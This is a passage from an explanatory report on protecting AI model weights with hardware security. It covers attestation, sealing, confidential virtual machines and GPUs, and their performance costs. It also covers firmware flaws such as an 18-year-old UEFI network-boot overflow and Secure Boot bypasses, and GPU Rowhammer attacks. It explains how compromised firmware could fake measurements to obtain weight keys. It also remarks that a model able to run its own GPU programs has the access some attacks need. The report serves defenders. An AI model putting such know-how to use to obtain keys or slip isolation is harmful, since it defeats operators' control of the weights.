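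A server consists of several computers, so the main processor's report doesn't cover the GPU's firmware unless something has measured it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it and sends it on. If the report leaves out the GPU, it doesn't cover the chip that will hold the model weights.

Attestation also gives attackers a strong reason to target the key service. An intruder who can edit its reference values only has to add 787 to the list, and the altered server will pass. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change these values or the rules for applying them. Sokolov likewise concludes that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier rather than removing the need for it.

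### Sealing

The example server depends on the key service every time it starts. Sealing removes this dependence. The server gives the weight key to its TPM, which encrypts it and will decrypt it only while the register holds 509. The encrypted key can stay on an ordinary disk. After a normal restart, the register reaches 509 and the TPM returns the key. With the altered boot loader, the register reaches 787 and the TPM does not return the key, even if the server has no network connection.

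Updates are the main difficulty. Release 9 will produce a new register value, so the server has to calculate that value and seal the key again before it restarts. Updating a chip without restarting it can cause the same problem. A chip that went from version A to B to C while running has recorded all three, but after the next restart it will record only C. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra handles this case for other firmware on the chip by predicting the key that will match the shorter history, so the server can reseal its secrets before the restart.

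Google's DICE profile gives each layer a second secret, used only for sealing. This secret leaves out the hash of the code and depends mainly on whose signatures the device accepts and whether the device is in normal, debug or recovery mode. Sealed data therefore survives an update, but release 7 gets the same sealing secret as release 8. Google says this kind of sealing works well only with verified boot.

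Google describes versioned keys as a stronger protection that needs extra hardware. The hardware can derive keys for the current version and earlier ones, but not later ones. For example, release 9 can open data that release 8 sealed, but release 7 can't.

Even sealing to an exact register value may not protect the key if an attacker reinstalls old software. While release 7 was current, the server sealed the weight key to 210. An intruder who kept a copy of the sealed key can reinstall release 7, start the server and exploit the flaw. The TPM will return the key because the register holds 210. A version counter in the fuses would prevent this, as would encrypting the weights with a new key after every security update. With a key service and no sealed copies, the company only has to remove 210 from one list of accepted values. A key service is probably better for weights that are worth stealing,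 although servers can't restart while it is down.

### After the key has arrived

The value 509 identifies the software that the server loaded. Release 8 may have an undiscovered flaw, which its signature and measurement would not reveal.

The value also describes the machine only at the moment of loading. The challenge shows that the TPM signed the report recently, but a server that started in March and answers a challenge in June reports measurements from March. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change right after it produces its evidence. If someone changes the weights in memory, as Eclypsium did in its demonstration, the register stays at 509 and every later report repeats that value.

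Some designs therefore add checks that continue after start-up. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) assumes that the machine starts securely but that nearly all its software may later turn hostile. A hardware gate between the processor and an AI accelerator lets a job start only if a separate device has approved that exact job and the approval hasn't been used before. In a test on a small embedded chip running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or resent. The gate controls which jobs the accelerator runs but doesn't protect the data in memory, so an intruder could still alter the weights.

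The key service can refuse the server's next request, but it can't take back a key it has already sent. If the company later discovers a break-in, it can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but that won't protect a copy the intruder has already decrypted.

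## How does hardware shield a running AI model from the software around it?

Once the server has the key, it decrypts the weights into memory, where the kernel or hypervisor on an ordinary machine can copy them. In theory the server could compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, says such methods are still too immature for AI models. The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment. The processor works on unencrypted data as usual, but the hardware prevents the machine's other software from reading or changing that data while the program runs.

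Early trusted execution environments were poorly suited to AI. Designs such as Intel's SGX had tight memory limits and needed purpose-built software, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer processors can shield an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, in which ordinary programs run with little or no change. But this enlarges the trusted computing base, because the virtual machine's operating system is now inside the shield and a flaw in it can expose the model's weights.

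### Inside a confidential virtual machine

Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the hypervisor still creates and runs the virtual machine, but a component outside its control handles the sensitive steps. For Intel, this component is the TDX module, a program that runs in a special processor mode with its own reserved memory. AMD uses a small separate processor on the same chip.

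Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe how a TDX machine starts:

1. The hypervisor chooses an identifier for an encryption key. The TDX module sets up the key itself in the hardware, and the hypervisor never learns it.
2. The hypervisor hands over blocks of memory, called pages, along with the software to put in them. The module adds the pages to the new machine and measures their contents.
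3. The module finalises the measurement, and only then can the machine run. An attestation can later report this measurement to a key service.

From then on, the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. A hypervisor without the key can't read the model weights stored there.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from saving an encrypted page and restoring it later, or from swapping two pages, because neither requires decryption. If the page held a safety filter's settings, the older copy might have the filter switched off. AMD's and Intel's processors therefore also check who owns each page. AMD's processors keep a table that lists, for every page, the virtual machine that owns it and the address that machine uses for it. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages it doesn't own, and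 if the hypervisor moves a page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data. On Intel's processors, the TDX module controls the address tables for private memory.

The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, carries its network and disk traffic, and can pause it or shut it down. It can also move a running machine to another server, but the TDX module encrypts the machine's memory before the hypervisor receives it. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines of code that Intel added to the module, and therefore to the trusted computing base, between versions 1.0 and 1.5, mainly to support these moves and to run virtual machines inside one another.

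### Adding the GPU

A confidential virtual machine is of little use for AI if it has to send the weights to an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper-generation H100. The operator switches the mode on and resets the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, then checks the GPU's certificate and sets up encryption keys with the GPU. The GPU also signs a report on its firmware and settings, which the tenant can check before sending any work. In this mode, the GPU disables tools that developers normally use to trace its programs, because they could leak protected data.

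The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host can't read the protected part of the GPU's memory. Yin and Wang (2026) describe in *The Serialized Bridge* how data moves between these two memories. The driver encrypts a block of data and places it in ordinary shared memory, and the GPU fetches the block and decrypts it. Results come back the same way, and commands sent to the GPU are also encrypted.

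Sources disagree about whether the data stays encrypted after that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Yin and Wang, drawing on other researchers' detailed reconstruction of the design, say that the hardware isolates this memory but does not encrypt it. Yin and Wang are probably right, since Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and took the security as given. The difference matters mainly if an attacker has physical access, and even then the memory would be hard to tap because it is in the same package as the GPU.

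Large models need several GPUs. On Hopper, one tenant has to take the whole group of connected GPUs, because the design treats the NVLink connections between them as private. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic, so tenants can share a server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants on an eight-GPU machine, with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own GPUs. However, a program on the host still sets the routes between GPUs, and a tenant can't yet attest that program or the routes. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, announced in January 2026, extends confidential mode to a rack of 72 GPUs and their processors.

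### From storage to answer

In the running example, the company's weights are in cloud storage and a customer is about to type a question. What follows describes who could read the data along the way, assuming everything is set up well.

| Where the data is | Its form | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Encrypted | Anyone to whom the key service will release the key |
| Prompt on its way to the server | Encrypted for one attested virtual machine | The customer and that machine |
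| Virtual machine's memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, plain inside the processor | Software inside the virtual machine |
| Shared memory between processor and GPU | Encrypted | The virtual machine and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plain, behind a hardware barrier | GPU firmware and the program running the model |
| Links between GPUs | Plain on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | On Hopper, also someone who taps the links |
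| Answer on its way back | Encrypted | The customer and the virtual machine |

The second row requires software on the customer's side. Google Cloud offers a toolkit that sets up an encrypted connection tied to the server's attestation, so that only the attested server can decrypt the prompt. Stanford researchers found no ready-made code for a similar link when they built one from a laptop to a server with an H100 and SEV-SNP, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

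Many services decrypt the prompt on an ordinary front-end server before passing it to the protected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the service provider has seen the prompt by then. The weights may still be safe, but the customer gains very little privacy.

The first row depends on the key service. If that service runs in the same cloud account as everything else, an attacker with one stolen administrator login can change its rules. A key service inside the trusted execution environment avoids this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is hard to build. They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model.

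All of this assumes the program inside the virtual machine doesn't leak what it decrypts. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for leaks, but whoever compiles the program could add one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file. The hash in the attestation then corresponds to code the customer can read.

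### What the protection costs

Published slowdowns from confidential mode range from about 1% to about 40%. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested an H100 that had to keep swapping language models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%. The table compares this result with the two Blackwell studies. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs, and SGLang is a widely used program for serving language models.

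| Study | GPU | Model and setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| | | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
| | | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 1.5% |
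| | Eight B200s | Training in-house models | 10–13% |

The GPU's calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the processor and the GPU. In their B300 tests, sustained transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and transfers that normally overlap had to run one at a time.

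A model generates text in steps, each producing the next piece of text for every request in progress, and the processor must send commands to the GPU at every step. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When a serving program called vLLM ran the model Qwen3.5-9B, it sent about 185 commands per step. Those delays add roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so throughput fell by a third. The slowdown almost disappeared when they packed all the commands of a test program's step into one bundle.

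Yin and Wang rejected this explanation for their own vLLM slowdown. They traced nearly all of the lost time to small copies of data from the processor to the GPU, about six per step, each of which took 44 times as long as usual. The studies used different GPUs, models and software versions, so both findings could be correct for the machines tested. Either way, software written for ordinary GPUs makes many small transfers because they normally take almost no time.

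Better software therefore recovers much of the loss. When Yin and Wang turned off one vLLM option that tries to overlap transfers, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. They also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure channels at once. A similar loader might have helped with the model swapping that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested, though nobody has shown this on their setup.

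Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduced the bandwidth of these links by 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and it accounts for the slowdown in training. When MiniMax-M2.7 ran on eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1–4% for answers of 2,048 tokens, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt.

The 1.1% in the table is a little low because the GPU had time to spare at 1.19 requests per second, so a slower connection barely affected the total. The 1.5% is more informative because Asad and Grunseid repeated that test five times on a busy machine, but they work for the company Confidential.ai and have an interest in low figures. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which also sells confidential computing, and reported much larger losses, mostly from single runs. An operator who tunes the software can probably expect to lose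 a few per cent when serving a large model, while one who installs the standard version might lose a third. Faster GPUs could increase the loss. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 sped up the calculations but not the transfers.

### Who promises what to whom

The largest deployments protect ordinary users' prompts from the company that runs the service. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that it will use people's data only to answer the request, that it won't keep the data afterwards, and that even its own administrators can't see it. Apple built the servers around its own chips, with a Secure Enclave and verified boot, and removed the remote login tools that administrators normally use. It also publishes the software images in a public log. A user's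 phone encrypts the request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log.

In 2026 Apple began to rely on other companies' hardware. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the data is never stored. *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026) adds that Apple's most advanced cloud model runs in Google's data centres. Apple's promise to users sounds much the same as in 2024, but it now depends on NVIDIA's chips and on hardware in Google's data centres.

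In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a service that would let WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise messages or help write them. Meta promises that nobody else, including Meta and WhatsApp, can read those messages. The service combines confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, and sends requests through another company's relay to hide who made them. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google promises users that not even Google can access their data.

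Cohere, a Canadian AI company, makes a similar promise to businesses. Its encrypted Model Vault, launched in September (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*), runs models in a confidential virtual machine. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, customers do not have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider. They do have to trust some closed-source firmware from the hardware vendor. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an Intel service checks the attestations, so on a server with Intel processors, Intel is checking evidence from its own chip.

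Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that also protects the model weights. Only a small program called the loader is allowed to decrypt them, and it passes them to the AI chips. Most of the serving software runs outside the loader and can change often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed, and a key server releases keys only after checking the loader's attestation. Prompts get weaker protection because a separate front-end server also decrypts and processes them.

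The loader runs in its own virtual machine, but Anthropic had no well-established way to share encrypted memory with an AI chip, so it relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. TDX and SEV-SNP, by contrast, are meant to withstand a malicious hypervisor. Anthropic describes the work as early research and makes no promises to customers yet. It has kept investing in the field, buying the confidential computing company Opaque in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) links the purchase to protecting the workflows of AI agents.

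*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It also argues that weights decrypted only inside such a cloud gain the same protection as users' prompts, so a thief would have to break the system that keeps those prompts private. This is true of theft from the running servers, but not of theft from a training cluster or backup that holds another copy.

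### What the chip makers leave out

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each state which attacks their protection should withstand. They treat the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its start-up firmware and other tenants as possible attackers. They do not promise availability. Swidowski and colleagues explain that a TDX host can deny a virtual machine the resources it needs, so a cloud operator who can't read a model can still switch it off.

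These protections only partly cover physical attacks. Memory encryption protects the data if a thief pulls out a memory module and reads it elsewhere, but Intel and AMD don't promise to stop someone who attaches equipment to the memory connections of a running server. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two, for threats up to the most capable states, require a trusted execution environment with protection against physical attack.

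The promised protection is also weaker against side channels, which leak information through timing or patterns of memory access. AMD leaves it to developers of the software inside the virtual machine to defend against many of these. Swidowski and colleagues acknowledged the risk of leaks through memory access patterns but excluded them from their review of TDX.

Customers always have to trust the chip maker. A customer who attests a TDX machine has checked the virtual machine and the version of Intel's module, but still relies on Intel to have written the module correctly. Even Google's reviewers, who worked with Intel and had the module's source code, could not examine MCHECK, the Intel component that verifies the platform's configuration, because its source code was not available to them.

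## What happens when the approved firmware has a flaw?

The key service in the running example sends the weight key to any server that reports the right measurements. If firmware release 8 has a serious flaw, its signature and hash won't reveal it, and every server that passes the check will have the flaw.

A widespread example is CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their UEFI firmware. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) The flaw dates from April 2008. For 18 years vendors signed firmware that contained it, and verified boot let that firmware run, as designed.

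### A mistake in the network-boot code

A laptop normally loads its operating system from its own disk, but servers often load theirs over the network, which lets an operator install or repair thousands of machines without visiting them. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), many servers try the network first every time they power on.

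The firmware therefore has to exchange messages with other machines before any operating system is running. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* describes the code this requires over IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. The firmware must be able to get an address, look up the boot server's name and download files, and the code for each of these steps interprets data from outside the machine.

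The 2008 mistake is in how the firmware handles error messages, which network equipment sends when a delivery goes wrong. Faisal explains in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) that the firmware copies each error message into a 504-byte space but miscalculates how much to copy when the message is longer. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls what is written there may be able to run their own code.

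Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, using a review system built on its Gemini models. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the system cross-checks possible findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing it on.

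Maintainers had revised this code four times, according to Faisal, and security auditors and automated testing projects had examined it without noticing the problem. But NetworkPkg, the part of EDK II that contains it, had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Quarkslab's nine PixieFail flaws, disclosed in January 2024, were in the same package. In February 2026 TianoCore, the project behind EDK II, ranked NetworkPkg as its most urgent package without a maintainer. The vacancy probably lasted because many companies build products on EDK II and none of them owns it, so each can hope that another will pay for the upkeep.

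### Past Secure Boot, with Secure Boot on

Google's researchers turned the flaw into a working attack in their lab. The Hacker News reports that a small piece of attack code repaired the memory it had damaged, so that the machine wouldn't crash, and then altered the firmware's signature checks. Secure Boot was still on, but according to the engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra, "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint".

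Secure Boot could not prevent this because its checks are part of the same firmware. An attacker who runs code in that firmware before the checks happen can change how they work, while the Secure Boot setting remains "enabled".

The attacker needs no password but must be on the local network and reach the machine while it is booting over that network, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Sending the oversized messages reliably crashes the machine, but running code on it also requires knowing which firmware build it has. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports Red Hat's assessment that this route does not expose machines that boot from a local disk or are already running. By 2 December nobody had reported a real attack, though exploit code was reportedly available in three public repositories.

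These limits protect a data centre less than they protect a single machine. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers and each boots over the network once a week for two minutes. Each server is exposed only 0.02% of the time, but together they are exposed for 20,000 minutes in a 10,080-minute week, so on average about two are exposed at any moment. Large operators also buy identical machines in bulk, so an attacker who learns one server's firmware build may know it for thousands.

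### What a root of trust would have noticed

Suppose the example server also has a chip like Google's Titan, which checks the start-up firmware in flash memory at power-on. The check passes because release 8 is genuine. The attack doesn't change the flash memory. The attacker's code exists only in working memory and arrives after the chip has finished its check.

Measured boot can fail too. In the earlier example, an altered boot loader could not escape detection, because sound firmware had measured it before it ran. Here the attacker's code is inside the firmware, which does the measuring. It can start a doctored boot loader and submit 305, the measurement of the genuine one. The doctored loader can then start a doctored operating system and submit 871. The register ends at 509, the TPM signs that value, and the key service sends the weight key to a machine that the attacker controls.

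Google's attack, as The Hacker News describes it, only disabled the signature checks. If it left the measurements alone, the register would have exposed the unsigned system, and a key service would have refused to give it keys. However, code that could disable the checks could also have falsified the measurements. DICE has a similar weakness because the firmware holds its own secret while it runs. An attacker who compromises the firmware can combine that secret with the hash of the genuine boot loader to derive the loader's keys.

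The root of trust would detect an attempt to make the change permanent, because code written into the flash memory would fail the check at the next power-on. Attack code that isn't written there disappears at the next restart, and the attacker has to repeat the attack. That is a useful limit on someone who wants to control a server for months, but copying the model weights may take only one session.

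Attestation also helps with the repair by showing the operator which servers still run release 8. But the company can't stop accepting 509 until the fixed firmware exists. Until then, the operator can turn off network boot on servers that don't need it and isolate the network that the others boot from, as ThreatRoundup advises.

A confidential virtual machine depends less on the host's start-up firmware, which Intel and AMD treat as potentially hostile. But it has its own start-up firmware, which also often comes from EDK II. Updating one doesn't fix the other. ThreatRoundup notes that the operating system's firmware package fixes virtual machines but not the physical host.

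### From discovery to repair

The dates below show the repair's progress so far. HPE and Supermicro make servers, and Project Mu is Microsoft's version of EDK II.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | A programmer introduces the mistake |
| November 2010 | The same mistake enters the IPv6 code |
| May 2026 | Google finds it |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic finds it |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
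| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory, with a severity of 9.5 out of 10 |
| 26 October 2026 | Microsoft fixes Project Mu |
| 11–13 November 2026 | HPE builds fixed firmware for several server lines |
| Early December 2026 | Supermicro offers fixes by model, for many older boards only on request |

About five months passed between Google's discovery and the fix in EDK II. HPE was fast, with its first fixed build ready 27 days later. But a vendor's build only helps once the operator has tested and installed it and restarted the server, and operators don't like restarting machines that customers are using. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. ThreatRoundup reports Anthropic's estimate for critical flaws of this kind as 6 to 12 months or more.

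Counting from 15 October, that means many servers will get the fix between April and October 2027, 11 to 17 months after Google found the flaw. The flaw is public for most of that time. A server that went into service in 2020 will have had the flaw for its whole working life.

Keeping the flaw secret for longer might not have helped much. Faisal reports that Anthropic treats the double discovery as a warning that others with similar tools could have found it too. He says the two discoveries came within weeks of each other, while The Hacker News gives dates three to four months apart, but the warning is reasonable either way. According to ThreatRoundup, EDK II's maintainers now argue that secrecy achieves little when someone else's AI can rediscover a flaw cheaply.

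### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

In July 2026 the security company ESET reported 11 defective programs that Secure Boot had kept accepting for years because their old signatures were still valid. The programs are shims, small boot loaders that let Linux start on machines whose firmware trusts Microsoft's key. Microsoft signs the shim, which contains the Linux distributor's own key and uses it to check the next boot stage. Distributors therefore don't have to get their keys into every computer.

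Developers had fixed flaws in the shim project over the years, but not every distributor updated its copy. SecurityWeek reports that most of the 11 shims were version 0.9 or earlier and that Microsoft revoked them only in June 2026. An attacker can bring one of these shims to a machine that has never used it. The firmware accepts Microsoft's signature and runs the shim, whose flaw then lets the attacker start unapproved code.

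Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) says that at least one shim dated from 2013 and that Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. *CVE-2026-8863* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that the attacker needs administrator rights or some other way to change how the machine starts. This requirement only slightly lessens the seriousness of the flaw, because Secure Boot exists partly to stop an intruder who already has administrator rights from getting beneath the operating system. Neither account shows that criminals used the shims during those years.

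Attestation does better here than Secure Boot, which accepts anything with a valid signature that nobody has specifically banned. Because the firmware is sound, it records the old shim's measurement before running it, and that measurement doesn't match any of the few that the key service accepts.

### Why revocation is slow

Nobody can remove a signature from copies of a file already in circulation, so each machine keeps a list of banned software, called the DBX, which its firmware blocks from running. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a notice from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends DBX updates for a similar set of signed start-up programs. Machines without the update will still accept those programs.

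Updating the list of banned boot loaders carries a risk that ordinary security updates usually don't. A machine that still uses a banned boot loader won't start after the update, and neither will old recovery disks. In August 2024, a Microsoft update meant to block old Linux boot loaders left many computers with both Windows and Linux unable to start Linux. An operator with thousands of servers therefore has to find out which boot loader each one uses, replace the old ones and only then ban them.

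The list also has to fit in a small protected memory, typically 32 KB. The shim's developers calculated that the response to a single 2020 flaw, BootHole, used about a third of it. They then added generation numbers to newer shims, so that one entry can ban every shim below a certain generation. This works much like the security version number in Caliptra's fuses. The shims ESET found are too old to have generation numbers.

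A blog post with no named author, theconfigpig's *There's no patch for Secure Boot's signed-binary problem*, says these list updates are slow to push, dangerous to apply and dependent on twenty vendors who had so far said nothing. The post is a weak source for how long revocation takes, but its account of the difficulty is consistent with what happened in 2024.

### When the check itself is wrong

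Approved firmware can also contain a legitimate tool that attackers can misuse. Many vendors include the UEFI Shell, a command line for servicing machines that can display and change memory before the operating system starts, according to CERT/CC. Firmware often hides the Shell when Secure Boot is on. According to a statement from the firmware supplier AMI in a CERT/CC notice (2026), a logic error in AMI's code for hiding the Shell allowed an attacker with administrator rights to get it back and then bypass Secure Boot completely. Insyde, another firmware supplier, rated the problem's severity 8.2 out of 10.

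A flaw in a management controller's checks can have longer-lasting effects. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw in the checks on its controllers, which NVIDIA's security team had found. That September, Binarly reported two new ways around the same checks. It showed that one got around the January fix and that the other also defeated the controller's root-of-trust check. Both required administrator access to the controller. An attacker with that access could install their own firmware, which would survive reinstalling the server's operating system and could give them control of the whole machine.

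Binarly found that an attacker could get altered firmware installed on Supermicro's controller without forging a signature. Supermicro's firmware images include a table that lists which parts of the image the signature covers. An attacker could put a false table in a part that the signature did not cover, and the controller would use it. The controller would then check the signature against genuine Supermicro data, find it valid and install the altered firmware. Caliptra's signed header prevents this kind of substitution. Supermicro released new firmware for both flaws.

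Requiring administrator access keeps out fewer attackers than one might hope. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and others. RunZero's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet that should normally be on a private network.

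Some controllers can also be attacked from the server itself. Two widely used controller chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, had hardware links that let privileged software on the main processor read and write the controller's memory without logging in. The flaw became public in January 2019. Firmware can switch the links off, but affected products kept shipping for years.

PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was a failure of key management. Hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from AMI as their top-level Secure Boot key. Some copies of the key were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half had leaked. Anyone with the private key could approve their own start-up software on any of those machines, and the signature checks would accept it.

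### Flaws that last as long as the chip

All the flaws described so far can be patched in principle, but in practice a patch also depends on the vendor still supporting the product. Binarly (2024) found an almost six-year-old flaw in lighttpd, a small web server, inside the firmware of an Intel server product. Intel replied that the product had reached the end of its life and would get no more security updates, so the flaw will remain on those machines even though it could be fixed.

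If the flaw is in read-only code, even a willing manufacturer can't fix it. In September 2019 a researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the Boot ROM in Apple's chips that worked on iPhones from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017. Apple could correct the code in new chips, but the affected phones will always have the flaw. The attacker has to connect a cable to the phone, and the effect ends when the phone restarts, which greatly limits checkm8's use to a remote attacker.

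Some chips leave room for small corrections to their read-only code. A comparable flaw in the read-only code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console, became public in 2018. Later consoles left the factory with a correction burned into the chip's fuses, but consoles already sold could not get it.

Caliptra limits this risk by keeping only the first checks in read-only code and putting later functions in firmware that the vendor can update. The vendor can then fix most mistakes, but doing so requires signatures, version numbers and a way to withdraw old releases, all of which add delays.

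If the read-only code of a data-centre chip had a flaw, the chip's owner would have few good options. The key service could reject the certificates of every affected chip, but then those chips could no longer run the protected model. A company with 10,000 affected GPUs that cost $30,000 each would lose the use of $300 million of hardware, at least for its most valuable models. If the attack needed a cable, as checkm8 did, the company would probably keep using the chips and spend money on guarding the building instead.

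## How has hardware isolation been broken?

Even a server with flawless firmware depends on hardware to keep its running programs apart. Since 2025, researchers have broken that separation on NVIDIA GPUs and in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. All the attacks below are laboratory demonstrations, and they differ most in the access they need. Some need only permission to run a program on the GPU. Every tenant has that permission, as does a model that can write and run its own GPU programs, and a remote intruder may get it. Other attacks need control of the hypervisor or the start-up firmware, which a malicious cloud administrator already has. The rest need a person with a hardware device and physical access to the machine.

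### A program on the GPU

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed closely in rows. If a program reads the same row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This attack, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. The processor checks which addresses a program uses, but it can't check whether using them disturbs neighbouring cells.

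Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, used it against a GPU, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card. Their paper, *GPUHammer* (2025), reports eight flipped bits across four sections of the card's memory. One flip was enough to cause the collapse in a model's accuracy described earlier. The attacker needed only shared access to the card, which some cloud services provide by letting several customers take turns on one GPU. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair mistakes, stopped the attack but slowed models by up to 10%.

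By April 2026 the same kind of attack could take over the whole computer. A GPU keeps its own tables for translating memory addresses, and a flipped bit in one of them can give a program access to someone else's memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both work only if the server's IOMMU is off, as it is by default on many machines. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. A third attack, GPUBreach, gained full administrator rights even with the IOMMU on. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, its developers told NVIDIA in November 2025, and Google paid them a bounty.

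Error correction still stopped all of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it wasn't enough. Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier GPU attacks distracted it with decoy rows, but put about as much effort into the decoys as into the rows doing the damage. The Toronto team worked out when the defence acts and hit the damaging rows up to 6.6 times as hard. On the A6000, bit flips rose from 16 per gigabyte with GPUHammer to 114,488. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that a takeover now takes 1.1 minutes, when it would have taken 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method.

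With that many flips, some land close together. The error correction on these cards probably works on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but three can look like one wrong bit elsewhere in the block. The card then changes a correct bit and reports nothing. In partial tests of four card models with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

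With error correction turned on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. Recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes, so an attacker who kept this up could put a card out of service about a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours of hammering, the card had used up the spare memory in one section and flagged itself as defective.

The team could also take over the host. Preparation took four days, and the attack took under two minutes. After detecting a double error, the card needs about 10 milliseconds to stop the program responsible, but the attack finishes in less than one millisecond. Double errors work only with the IOMMU off. A triple error also works with the IOMMU on, because the card does not detect it, but the team found only one usable triple error.

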